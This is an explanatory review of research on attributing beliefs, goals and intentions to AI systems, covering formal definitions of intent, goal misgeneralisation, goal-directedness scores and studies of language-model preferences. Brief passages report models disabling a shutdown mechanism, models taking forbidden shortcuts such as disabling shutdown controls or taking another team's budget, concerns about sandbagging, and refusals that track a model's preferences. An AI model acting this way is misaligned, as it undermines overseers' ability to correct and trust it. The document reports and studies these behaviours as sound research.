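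Chalmers describes two principles for deciding what an internal state is about. One uses the state's causes, as when a unit in a network responds to cats. The other uses its effects, as when amplifying the state makes the system look for cats. His rough rule for desires is that a system desires an outcome if its actions would bring that outcome about if its beliefs were true. An interpreter must know the system's beliefs before using this rule to identify its desires, so the problem of separating the two remains even with full access to the system.

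*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, makes this objection. Following Willard Quine and Davidson, it argues that several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires may fit a system's behaviour and internal organisation equally well. If so, a thought log would partly reflect the interpreter's choices. The abstract concludes that researchers must either find strict constraints that single out one interpretation or give up the idea that attitudes are whatever the best interpretation assigns. Chalmers accepts that theories based only on what a state does often leave its content undetermined, and he favours combining them with evidence about what causes the state.

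How much this objection matters depends on how the system works. Suppose engineers find a quantity in a medical model that rises and falls with the evidence of disease, and that changing it alters the model's diagnosis, its answer to a patient's question and its estimate for an insurer, each in the way that a changed probability should. The three tasks have different stakes, so a single quantity that serves all of them is much more plausibly a belief about the disease than a concern about missing it. Other interpretations would still be possible, but they would be more contrived.

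Some systems may not represent beliefs and wants separately. A network trained only to decide whether to treat might compute a single score, equal to the odds of disease times the weight of a missed case relative to an unnecessary treatment, and treat whenever the score is at least 1. It would then have no separate probability to log. The same score of 1 could be described either as a risk of 0.2 with missed cases weighted four times as heavily, or as a risk of 0.5 with both mistakes weighted equally. A news feed that ranks stories by predicted clicks is easier to interpret in this respect, because it computes the chance of a click as a separate number, which engineers can compare with actual clicks.

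## Testing whether an outcome was intended or a side effect

A correct utility function isn't enough to determine what a system intends, because an agent can foresee an outcome, and even value it, without acting in order to cause it. Several researchers have proposed formal definitions of intention that also consider the agent's beliefs and its other options. One group has turned its definition into a test that an outside observer can run.

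### Guaranteeing the outcome

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Bob would have no reason to start the fire if he were sure to get the money anyway, so he intends to get the money. He would still start it if something else were sure to destroy the car, so the loss of the car is a side effect.

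Bob may even like the side effect. Suppose the money is worth 10 to him, the loss of the garage is worth −5, and he dislikes Alice enough that the loss of her car is worth 1. The fire is worth 10 + 1 − 5 = 6. The money without a fire is worth 10, so guaranteeing him the money would stop him. He therefore does not intend to destroy the car. If he hated Alice more, so that the loss of her car were worth 8, the fire would be worth 13. He would prefer the fire to the money alone (10) or the loss of the car alone (8). Only a guarantee of both, worth 18, would stop him, so he would intend both.

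Whether an agent intended an outcome also depends on what it believed. In another example, Louis is on his way to kill his uncle. He is so nervous that he loses control of his car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian, because he did not know who the pedestrian was.

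### The definition in symbols

Ward and colleagues make the test exact by using a causal model of the world as the agent believes it to be. The model has a variable for the agent's decision and variables for the agent's utility and other events. It also has random background conditions, such as whether a radio signal gets through. A setting is one complete combination of these conditions, and together with the agent's policy it determines everything else in the model.

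Let π be the agent's policy and π̂ a comparison policy that it could have followed instead. The agent intentionally causes an outcome if that outcome belongs to a set of outcomes *Y*, in a set of settings *W*, for which

E[*U* | π] ≤ E[*U* | π̂, with *Y* as under π in *W*]

The left side is the utility the agent expects from its own policy π. The right side is the utility it would expect from the comparison policy π̂ if the outcomes *Y* in the settings *W* still turned out as they would under π. If the right side is at least as large, those outcomes were reason enough to choose π over π̂. The sets must also be minimal, meaning that no smaller set of outcomes or settings satisfies the inequality.

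When Bob only mildly dislikes Alice, π is starting the fire, π̂ is leaving the garage alone, and *Y* contains only the money. The inequality is then 6 ≤ 10. It also holds if the car is added to *Y* (6 ≤ 11), but the minimality condition excludes the car.

The settings matter when an agent gets what it wants by luck. Ward and colleagues describe a spy who signals to enemy submarines to steer them into minefields. Sometimes the signal doesn't get through and a submarine picks a direction at random. If it then sails into the mines, the spy is pleased but did not intentionally cause that outcome, because it would have happened whatever the spy had signalled.

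The definition also counts means as intended. A robot that fetches coffee may have to get beans, work the espresso machine and stop people from switching it off. It intends each of these steps because its plan could leave out any step that was sure to happen anyway.

### Where definitions disagree

Ward and colleagues built on *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018), which uses nearly the same inequality to find which variables an agent intends to affect. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner then define the intended outcome as the best result the agent thinks possible for those variables. For example, a surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung intends to affect whether the patient lives. Survival is the best result, so the surgeon intends survival even if the patient dies.

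The second step can go wrong when luck produces the best result. Ward and colleagues imagine a video app that earns reward when the user keeps watching. It earns the most when the user falls asleep with the app open, but it can't cause this. Under the 2018 definition, the app intends the user to "watch" only when the user is asleep, whereas under the 2024 definition, it intends this only when its choice of video determines whether the user watches.

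One difficulty with both definitions is that the answer depends on which alternative the action is compared with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative was having no job, he intended both to earn the money and to impress her. If the alternative was a different job with the same pay that would have pleased his parents, he intended only to impress her.

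Whether an outcome counts as intended also depends on the choice of variables. In one version of the trolley problem, an agent can divert a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a loop of track. A man is standing on the loop, and hitting him will stop the trolley before it reaches the five. If the model has separate variables for the collision and the man's death, the agent intends to hit him but not to kill him. If a single variable covers both, the agent intends his death. Someone could therefore clear a system of intending harm by modeling the harm separately from the event that causes it.

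A student who studies for an exam poses a different problem. Studying has a utility of -1 for her, good grades have a utility of 10, and the job they will get her adds another 10. If she were sure to get the grades even without studying, she wouldn't study, since the job would follow. If she were sure only of the job, she would still study for the grades. The minimality condition therefore implies that she intends the grades but not the job, though Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that most people would say she intends both. The inequality in the 2024 definition gives the same result.

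Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, starts from criminal law instead, and defines three kinds of intent:

- An agent directly intends a result if it had other options, could observe or infer the result, foresaw that its act could cause it, and either aimed at it or had an option less likely to cause it.
- An agent also directly intends any step that is necessary for a result it directly intends.
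- An agent obliquely intends a side effect if it is almost certain that the side effect will follow from the act, or from the intended result.

The definitions give different answers for a man who plants a bomb on a plane to collect insurance on the plane. The bomb may not go off, but if it does, everyone on board will die. Under Ashton's definition, the man directly intends the payout and the explosion. He obliquely intends the deaths, because they are almost certain to follow from the explosion he intends. Under the other two definitions, the deaths are a side effect, because he would plant the bomb even if the passengers were sure to die anyway.

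*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) discusses a test by the legal philosopher Antony Duff that gives the same answer as those two definitions. On Duff's test, people intend the effects whose absence would make them regard their act as a failure. The bomber would not think his plan had failed if every passenger somehow survived the explosion, so on this test he does not intend their deaths.

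Courts would still treat the bomber as a murderer, so showing that a harm was a side effect does not necessarily excuse it. Oblique intent may also be easier to establish in an AI system. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), Ashton's companion paper, defines it without requiring knowledge of the actor's utility function, though an investigator would still need evidence of which outcomes the system predicted.

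Ashton's definition of direct intent is harder to defend, because of its clause about having an option less likely to cause the result. Ashton argues for the clause on the grounds that courts have to judge aims by actions, as when someone points a loaded gun at another person's head and fires. But taken literally, the clause makes almost every foreseen side effect a direct intention, since there is nearly always some option less likely to cause it. For example, the man who mows his lawn early on a Sunday would directly intend to wake his neighbour, because he could have stayed in bed.

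### Watching whether the choice changes

Few observers know an AI system's utility function or its causal model. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a behavioural version of their definition, which needs neither. An observer makes an intervention, a deliberate change to one feature of the situation, and sees whether the system changes its policy. Let Γ(*M*) be the policy the system follows in environment *M*. The system behaviourally intends the outcomes *Y* in the settings *W* if

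Γ(*M*) ≠ Γ(*M*, with *Y* as under π in *W*)

and the sets are again minimal. In other words, the observer guarantees the outcome that the system's own policy would have produced, and counts the outcome as intended if the system then does something else.

They prove that this version agrees exactly with the first one under two conditions:

1. The system is robustly optimal, so its policy has the highest possible expected utility under every intervention.
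2. It chooses π over the comparison policy only if π gives strictly more utility.

The proof relies on the fact that guaranteeing what π would have produced doesn't change what π is worth. If an optimal system switches to π̂ under the guarantee, then π̂ with the guarantee must be worth at least as much as π without it, which is the inequality in the first definition. Conversely, if π̂ with the guarantee is worth more than π, an optimal system has to switch. If they are worth the same, an optimal system could choose either, but the second condition ensures that it switches.

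Real systems often break the first condition. A trained system has encountered only some of the situations that an experimenter could create. In an unfamiliar one, it may keep behaving as it did in training, so the observer will miss an intention. It may also behave erratically, so the observer will infer an intention that isn't there. Richens and Everitt require much the same condition for an observer to recover a system's causal model.

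The second condition can fail when options are tied. If a robot has two equally good routes to the kitchen and picks one at random, it may change route after an intervention purely by chance. Language models' choices often vary by chance in this way, so an experimenter has to run each version many times and compare how often each choice occurs.

The behavioural test is also very permissive. A thermostat passes the test for intending to warm a room, because it turns the heating off if someone lights a fire there. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their definition could attribute intent to a very broad range of systems, and say it is more appropriate the better a system fits the model of a rational agent. The test assumes that the system is the kind of thing that has intentions, and helps to work out what they are.

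The test can also be applied to a single past event. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) proposes starting with a record of what an agent did and measuring the evidence that it acted intentionally. If the evidence is inconclusive, a program generates and tests similar scenarios until it can draw a conclusion or reaches a preset limit.

### Moving the coin

The best-known experiment of this kind predates the 2024 definition. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent received 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. An agent pursuing the coin and one pursuing the end of the level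 would have received the same scores, so training provided no way to distinguish them.

The researchers then put the coin at random places in the level. The agent still navigated skilfully, but it often missed the coin and went to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that a system keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue something other than what training rewarded. The problem became less common when they placed the coin at random in some of the training levels.

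Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found that slightly varying the coin's position during training was enough for the agent to learn to collect coins placed anywhere in the level. The training coins were placed at varying positions within the rightmost 20 per cent of the level.

Ward and colleagues apply their behavioural test to both kinds of agent. The agent from the original training still runs to the end when a coin is directly in front of it, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its policy. The agent from the more varied training goes for the coin, so they conclude that it intended to get the coin. The definition requires checking every smaller set of outcomes, but they did not do this because it would have been infeasible.

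Another possible explanation for the first agent's behaviour is that it learned to recognise a coin only when the coin is next to a wall, and runs past the others because it doesn't know what they are. The mistake would then be in its beliefs rather than its goal. An experimenter could test this by putting a wall next to a coin in the middle of the level. The behavioural test assumes that the observer and the system share a causal model, because an agent cannot respond to the guarantee if it cannot see it.

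Later work has looked for ways to prevent the problem and to rule out a lack of skill as its cause. *CoinRun* (2023) reports success with an agent that kept learning, without reward information, on levels where the coin had moved. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes agents trained on other small games, involving cheese, keys and chests, and tested on levels where the true goal and a substitute goal lead to different behaviour. Agents that did badly at the true goal could still pursue the substitute, which the researchers had never rewarded, so their failures weren't a general loss of ability.

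### Tests on language models

In 2024, Ward and colleagues also tried their behavioural test on OpenAI's GPT-4. They intervened by changing the prompt, and counted a change in the answer's meaning as a change of policy.

The researchers first told GPT-4 that its goal was to make the user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. When the user suggested a banana unprompted, it agreed and stopped hinting. When the user suggested an apple, it kept hinting, so mentioning a fruit was not enough to change its behaviour. When it was told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it tried to get the user to say "monkey" first. Since the researchers had given GPT-4 its goal, these experiments mainly check whether the test can detect a known intention.

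In another case, nobody had given GPT-4 a specific goal. A user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call the emergency services and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended aspirin unless they were allergic. The researchers take this change in advice as evidence that GPT-4 intended to get the user to seek medical help.

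Alternatively, GPT-4 may simply have learned to give one answer when a message mentions an ambulance and another when it doesn't. A system that acts to bring about an outcome should respond the same way however someone secures that outcome. An experimenter could check this by having the user write that they are in a hospital waiting room, or that a doctor who lives next door is coming over.

The test went wrong in the last case, in which GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, a plastic explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the behavioural definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have identified the instructions as being for an explosive until the user named C-4, in which case it did not intend to teach anyone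 to make it. Or it may have identified them from the start, and the new wording may have changed how it balanced being helpful against being harmless. A prompt that named C-4 but left out the user's claim to know how to make it would separate the effect of the name from that of the claim.

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) describes experiments in which language models disabled a shutdown mechanism. After the experiments, researchers disagreed in 2025 over whether the models were trying to preserve themselves or had received unclear instructions about what to prioritize.

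A later benchmark changes one factor at a time to avoid such ambiguity. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven office and computing tasks. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking credits from another team's budget or disabling the controls that would shut down a machine. The eight versions of each task differed in factors such as whether the rules forbade the shortcut, whether someone was watching, and how much was at stake. Each model tried every version three times.

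The models took the shortcut, or did something similar, in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1 per cent). Two of Google's Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of these cases. Blocking the official procedure, so that the model could finish the task only by breaking the rules, had the biggest effect. It raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, though most models still didn't take the shortcut in most runs. Stressing that success was critical had no comparable effect.

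The increase would be expected if the models took the shortcut to finish the task, but it could also occur because a model that cannot make progress may start trying whatever commands it finds. The benchmark includes a comparison closer to the behavioural test, in which the rules permit the shortcut in both versions but it is useful in only one. A model that takes the shortcut equally often in both isn't taking it to finish the task. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say that their label describes what a model did without attributing a cause.

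An intervention may also introduce a distraction. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that an agent's behaviour held up under changes to its environment that didn't make the task harder, but that the agent also reacted to irrelevant features that looked like goals. If the guarantee looks like a goal, a change in behaviour could be a reaction to the guarantee itself.

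### Measuring goal-directedness

Before asking what a system intends, an observer may want to know whether it pursues anything. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It measures how much better an observer can predict a system's decisions by supposing that it pursues a certain utility function than by guessing at random. For a single decision between *n* options,

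MEG = max over β of E[ln P_β(choice) − ln(1/*n*)]

P_β is the probability that a noisy chooser with that utility function and sensitivity β would make the same choice. For a series of decisions, the terms are summed. "Maximum entropy" means the chooser is as random as it can be while still doing equally well, so the prediction relies on as few assumptions as possible.

In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor, sees cheese at one end, and walks towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best-fitting noisy chooser also picks the cheese with probability 0.8, so the average logarithm of its predictions is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for two options. A mouse that always runs away from it gets the same score,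 because β can be negative, and one that moves at random scores 0. Rescaling the utilities doesn't change the score, because β adjusts to match.

If the observer doesn't know which utility function to test, a program can search a class of them and report the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tried both methods in a small grid world with a cliff, a goal square and a wind that sometimes blew the agent off course. As they made the agent's moves more random, both scores fell. When they then made the task easier by enlarging the goal area, the score for the true goal fell, but the highest score in the class stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicted its behavior better than the true goal did.

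The same thing happens when a mouse chooses among four doors, three of which have cheese behind them. If the mouse always takes the leftmost of the three, the hypothesis that it wants cheese predicts only that it will take one of them, and scores ln(1/3) − ln(1/4) = 0.29. The hypothesis that it wants what is behind that particular door scores higher, at ln 4 = 1.39, even though the mouse may want only cheese and have no reason to walk further.

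A low score is therefore weak evidence against a goal. The goal may be easy to achieve, the observer may have measured the wrong variable, or the system may lack the ability to reach the goal. If nothing the system does can affect the outcome, its score is always 0. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) gives the example of a mouse in a maze without cheese, which scores 0 for cheese however much it wants some. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to account for ability by measuring a model's abilities separately, then measuring how fully the model uses them in a larger task. By that measure, most of the models tested were not fully goal-directed.

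A low score also doesn't rule out intention on a particular occasion. Suppose the spy's signals always get through and the mines are equally likely to be east or west of the submarine. The spy then sends the submarine each way half the time, so the utility function "the submarine goes east" predicts the spy's signals no better than chance and scores 0. But whenever the mines are to the east, the spy intends the submarine to go east. To find the goal, an observer would have to include the position of the mines in the utility function.

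A high score doesn't establish intention either. Suppose Bob starts a fire whenever he has the chance, and each fire earns him money and destroys a car. "Bob wants the money" and "Bob wants the cars destroyed" then both get the highest possible score. As with the outrage stories and hooked readers, someone would have to separate the two outcomes to learn what he wants, for instance by moving the cars so that a fire still earns him money but doesn't destroy one.

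The score also applies only to the conditions in which the observer measured the system. MacDermott and colleagues note that two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if one early choice leads them into different surroundings. They suggest that interventions might distinguish true goals from those that happen to fit the observed behavior.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that any such measure can be objective. A mouse that goes to the cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and an observer can always describe the goal more specifically. They add that the calculation becomes intractable when agents respond to one another, such as two mice competing for the same cheese, where each has to guess what the other will do. They conclude that a score reflects how well a formal model fits a system.

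The point about fine distinctions weakens the behavioural test less than it weakens MEG. To find out whether the mouse wants that particular piece of cheese or just any cheese, an experimenter can swap the piece for another and watch what the mouse does. But each test answers only one question, and it can distinguish only between goals the experimenter has thought to compare.

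## Checking a fitted utility against other behaviour and known objectives

A fitted utility function may predict more choices of the kind it was fitted to but nothing else the system does. An experimenter can test this by using the function to predict a different kind of behaviour, such as how well the system performs a task when an outcome the function ranks highly depends on the result. To test the fitting method rather than one fitted function, the experimenter can train or instruct a system to pursue a known objective and see whether the method finds it.

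### Whether models work harder for outcomes they rank highly

People who care about an outcome usually try harder when it depends on them. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, looked for the same tendency in seven language models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. They first fitted utilities with Thurstone's model, as Mazeika and colleagues had done, in four domains. Three domains concerned saving the lives of people of different religions, people of different nationalities, or animals of different species, and the fourth concerned government policies. The 28 fits, one for each model in each domain, predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 0.944 and a minimum of 0.889.

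Most of the rankings were unsurprising, with elephants above cockroaches and more lives above fewer. But *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the study, reports that the models also valued people from sub-Saharan Africa far above Western Europeans, and atheists and Muslims far above Christians. If preferences like these affected how models work, users and the public would have good reason to worry.

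Each model then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports and translations from Chinese. The prompt presented the task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a specific outcome if the model's entry won. For each comparison, the model wrote two entries on the same task, one for an outcome in the top third of its ranking and one for an outcome in the bottom third. Three other language models judged the entries in both orders, without seeing the outcomes, and the majority vote decided the winner.

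Across 8,400 pairs, the entry written for the high-ranked outcome won 51.2 per cent of the comparisons that did not end in a tie. The 95 per cent interval runs from 48.7 to 53.6, so it includes an even split. Grant abstracts came closest to showing an effect, at 53.8 per cent, while translations were slightly below half, at 47.9 per cent. Zhou and Ackerman found no reliable advantage in any of the 28 combinations of model and task.

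A result like this means little on its own, because the test may be too insensitive to detect a difference. The judges might be unable to tell a good essay from a slightly better one, or the models might write equally well whatever prompt they are given. Zhou and Ackerman therefore kept the tasks and the judging the same and changed other things in the prompt.

| What the prompt included | What they compared it with | Comparisons won | 95% interval |
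|---|---|---|---|
| A high-ranked outcome | A low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6 |
| A plea for effort | The same prompt without the plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8 |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7 |
| A harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3 |
| A high-ranked outcome | The prompt without the plea | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4 |

The plea for effort improved the writing in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the models were able to write better and the judges were able to detect the improvement. Incident reports also grew by an average of 66 words after a plea, but by fewer than 2 words when the outcome was high-ranked.

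The last row of the table addresses another explanation, that the models were already doing their best for the low-ranked outcomes and could not do better. Entries with the plea beat entries from the prompt without it. If this explanation were right, entries written for high-ranked outcomes should also have beaten entries from the prompt without the plea, but they did not.

The models wrote worse when the sponsor would fund a harmful cause, even after Zhou and Ackerman had removed refusals. The models must therefore have taken in what the sponsor would fund, and this information could affect their work. Zhou and Ackerman chose the harmful causes themselves rather than taking them from the models' own rankings, and developers had probably trained the models to avoid these causes.

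They also checked whether the gaps in utility were too small to matter. The high-ranked side did not win reliably more often in pairs with larger gaps, and the models wrote no better when 1,000 human lives were at stake than when nothing was. Letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference either.

### What the null result leaves open

The interval allows for a small effect. At its upper end, high-ranked outcomes would win 53.6 per cent of the comparisons. That is 3.6 points above half, or about 13 per cent of the 26.8 points that the plea for effort added. An effect of that size would be hard to notice in any one essay.

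A larger gap in the argument is that a preference can guide choices without changing effort. A professional translator who votes for one party may translate the other party's leaflet just as well. Her preference would show in which leaflet she agreed to translate or which party she recommended to a friend. Similarly, a model that ranks some nationalities above others could write equally well for all of them and still do harm when it chooses whom to help. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that seemingly misaligned preferences are "not necessarily a safety concern". Their results support this for the quality of written work, but choices about who gets help need a separate test.

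The models' beliefs also matter, because the expected gain from trying harder is the utility gap between winning and losing multiplied by the extra chance of winning. If a model treats the sponsor as fictional, or assumes that a better essay would hardly improve its chances, the expected gain is close to zero however much it values the outcome. A model can respond to a plea for effort without making this calculation. An experimenter could ask each model how likely the sponsor is to pay and how much a better essay would help, then check whether utilities predict essay quality when both answers are high.

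A commenter on *Do LLMs Have Desires?* raised the related worry that it is hard to convince a model that lives depend on an essay while keeping the task realistic. The reply was that a more explicit prompt would also reveal what the experimenters wanted, and models readily pick up on such cues.

The choice of outcomes may also have affected the result. In three of the four domains, even the low-ranked outcome was that a person or animal would live. Models might respond to whether an outcome is good or bad, but not to how good it is. That would fit both the near-even split between high- and low-ranked outcomes and the worse writing for harmful ones. A utility function that covered the harmful causes would presumably rank them lowest, and would then predict writing quality at that end of the scale. Policies are the best domain for testing this because a model may oppose the policies it ranks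 low.

### Advice, refusals and accuracy

Advice is a more natural place than effort to look for the effects of a preference. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested the advice of five models from two companies, which they do not name. They had each model compare every pair of 72 entities a user might donate to, and converted the answers into Elo scores. They also asked for a direct ranking of 36 of them. The two orders agreed closely, with rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.92 (1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation).

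In separate conversations, the researchers then asked the models which of two entities a user should donate to. The correlation between preference and advice was 0.94 to 0.98. When the researchers asked how to divide $100,000 among 36 entities, the correlation was 0.80 to 0.91. No prompt told the models to act on their preferences, but the question about pairs acknowledged that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences.

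These correlations are strong, but the prediction was easy. "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I give to?" are nearly the same question, and a model could answer both from a single estimate of which organisation does more good. The result does show that, whatever the source of the ranking, the advice such a model gives users tends to follow it.

Refusals also followed the ranking. The researchers repeated each question about a pair until the model answered, up to 100 times, and counted the attempts. In all five models, questions about less-preferred entities took more attempts, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. The models might be avoiding help for entities they dislike, or they might be cautious about controversy. Three of the models cited neutrality in 27 to 30 per cent of refusals about the least-preferred quarter of entities, compared with 1 to 2 per cent for the most-preferred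 quarter. If the low-ranked entities were also more controversial, caution could have both lowered their rank and caused the refusals. Comparing entities that people find equally controversial would help separate the two explanations.

The effects on performance were much weaker. The models read a passage and answered a yes-or-no question about it, and the prompt said a correct answer would let the user donate prize money to a named entity. Two models were slightly more accurate when the money would go to an entity they preferred. For one of these, accuracy rose from 88.9 per cent for the least-preferred entities to 89.5 per cent for the most-preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. A third model showed the opposite tendency, and the remaining two showed no significant relationship.

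Slama and colleagues also tried longer tasks, in which a model could search the web and run programs. They found no effect in any model, but they used only ten entities for each model and say the test could have missed a small effect.

They suggest two explanations for the contrast. Training models to be helpful may make them perform well no matter who benefits. If so, preferences could matter more where that training is weaker. Or the preferences may be loose associations learned from text, which can decide a comparison but are too weak to affect much else. Both explanations also fit the writing experiments.

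The study began from a concern about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Slama and colleagues say they did not measure sandbagging directly. A difference of less than one percentage point would not establish it, because a model could read slightly better when a prompt mentions a familiar charity without deliberately doing worse when the prompt mentions another.

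### Altruism in questionnaires and in games

Neither writing essays nor giving advice forces a model to give up something for itself. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, used games in which a model's own earnings could conflict with its partner's earnings or with the environment. They tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Each model first answered a battery of 15 economic choice tests, most of them established measures of generosity and concern for the environment. It then played three games for up to five rounds against a scripted partner whose rule the prompt disclosed:

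- In the public goods game, each token a player contributes returns less than one token to that player, but more than one token to the two players together.
- In the collective-risk dilemma, both players may lose part of what they kept if their joint contribution falls below a threshold.
- In the common-pool resource dilemma, both players draw on a shared stock that can run out.

Moves also changed an environmental score, which the players saw but could not spend. For the tests and the games alike, Abels and colleagues used one utility function:

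U = (1/10) × {θₘ[(1 − θₐ)X + θₐY] − θₑ|X − Y| + θᵥE}

X is the model's own earnings, Y is its partner's, and E is the environmental score. The weights θₘ, θₑ and θᵥ apply to money, inequality and the environment, and their absolute values add up to 1. The altruism parameter, θₐ, is the share of the money weight that goes to the partner's earnings. When θₐ = 0, only the model's own tokens count towards the money term, and when θₐ = 0.5, a token counts the same whoever gets it.

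Suppose each contributed token returns 0.6 to the contributor and 0.9 to the partner. Contributing one token then costs the player 0.4 and gives the partner 0.9. If only money matters, a player with θₐ = 0.5 values this at 0.5 × (−0.4) + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.25 and should contribute. A player with θₐ = 0 values it at −0.4 and should keep the token. Players should contribute once θₐ is above about 0.31.

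A player may also keep its tokens because it plans badly, so Abels and colleagues estimated several kinds of decision error together with the preferences. Their formula allows for a player that chooses noisily, gives less weight to later rounds, sometimes looks only one round ahead, tends to repeat its last move, and occasionally moves at random. This reduces the risk of mistaking poor planning for selfishness, but the ambiguity between preferences and decision procedures that Armstrong and Mindermann described remains. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that the data may not separate the two uniquely.

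When the prompt gave no instructions about what to value, all three models showed an altruism of about one half in the tests but close to zero in every game. The weight on the environment was also high in the tests and much lower in the games, falling almost to zero for all three models in the common-pool game.

Bad planning cannot be the whole explanation. In the last round of every game, when there was nothing left to plan for, all three models still earned more for themselves than the fits from the tests predicted. Yamin and colleagues had found a similar mismatch between the costs that models stated and the costs that best fitted their diagnoses.

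The models may have seemed more selfish in the games than in the tests because they inferred different tasks from the two. A prompt with rounds, tokens and a partner resembles a game that one is supposed to win, while a question about dividing money resembles a test of fairness. The gap therefore doesn't show that the games reveal the models' true selfishness better than the tests do. Abels and colleagues used only one description of each game, so rewording the games would be a good next step. If the same payoffs produced more altruism when described as two neighbours sharing a well, the original wording would partly explain the low figure.

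### Predicting one game from another

Abels and colleagues also gave the models 23 sets of instructions with known priorities, which let them compare their estimates with what each model was supposed to value. An instruction might tell a model to care only about its own money, or to divide its concern equally between money and the environment. The correlation between the instructed priorities and the estimates was 0.92 in the collective-risk dilemma, 0.89 in the public goods game, 0.87 in the common-pool game and 0.83 in the tests.

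The method recovered extreme instructions well in most cases. In the games, the average estimate was 0.052 for models instructed to show no altruism and 0.929 for those instructed to show complete altruism. The method was less accurate at intermediate weights. Targets of one third and one half for money produced nearly equal averages of 0.471 and 0.484.

The estimates also matched one extreme instruction poorly in the common-pool game. When a model's instructions told it to value only the environment, the estimated weight was only 0.423 in that game, compared with 0.985 in the collective-risk dilemma and 0.879 in the public goods game. The models may have followed the instruction less faithfully there. Another possible explanation is that heavy use of the common pool lowers the return on each unit of effort, so a player who cares about money and one who cares about the resource may both hold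 back. Their moves would then be weaker evidence of which of the two they value.

Finally, the researchers took the preferences and decision errors they had estimated in one game and used them, unchanged, to predict moves in another. In most comparisons, these predictions were at least as accurate as those of a perfect planner that followed the instructed preferences, and they were more accurate in every transfer to the collective-risk dilemma. Accuracy fell modestly in a few cases, such as when they used estimates from the common-pool game to predict Muse's moves in the public goods game. Preferences estimated in different games also generally agreed better with each other than with those estimated from the tests, especially for money and the environment.

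This is better evidence of a stable pattern than a good fit within one game, but the benchmark was easy to beat because it made no allowance for error. The prompts for both games also contained the same instructions, which alone would produce some agreement. The uninstructed models provide a cleaner comparison, and their altruism was near zero in all three games. So the fits seem to carry over between games of this kind, although the fits from the tests did not carry over to the games.

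### Recovering a reward from a trained language model

An instruction in the prompt is an easy goal to find, since the model can read it before every move. A harder test is to recover an objective used in training. Developers often train a language model with a second model, called a reward model, that scores the language model's answers as a person might. In principle, inverse reinforcement learning could recover those scores from the trained model's answers.

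Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tried this with two small language models called Pythia, which have 70 million and 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They trained both with a reward for avoiding toxic language. Then they took non-toxic outputs from the trained model as examples of what it prefers, and toxic outputs from the untrained version as examples of what it avoids. The recovered reward for an output *o* had the form

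R(*o*) = *w* · *h*(*o*) + *b*

Here *h*(*o*) is a list of numbers describing the model's internal activity when it processes the output *o*. The program adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* to make the preferred output in each pair score well above the toxic one. It penalises a pair more heavily if the toxic output scores higher.

The researchers tested the recovered rewards on 500 new sentences, half of them toxic. The smaller model's reward classified 84.15 per cent correctly, and the larger model's classified 88.52 per cent correctly. Training fresh copies of the models with the recovered rewards produced results close to those of the original training. In the smaller model, the measured probability of toxic text fell from 12.38 to 6.71 per cent with the original reward and to 6.15 per cent with the recovered one.

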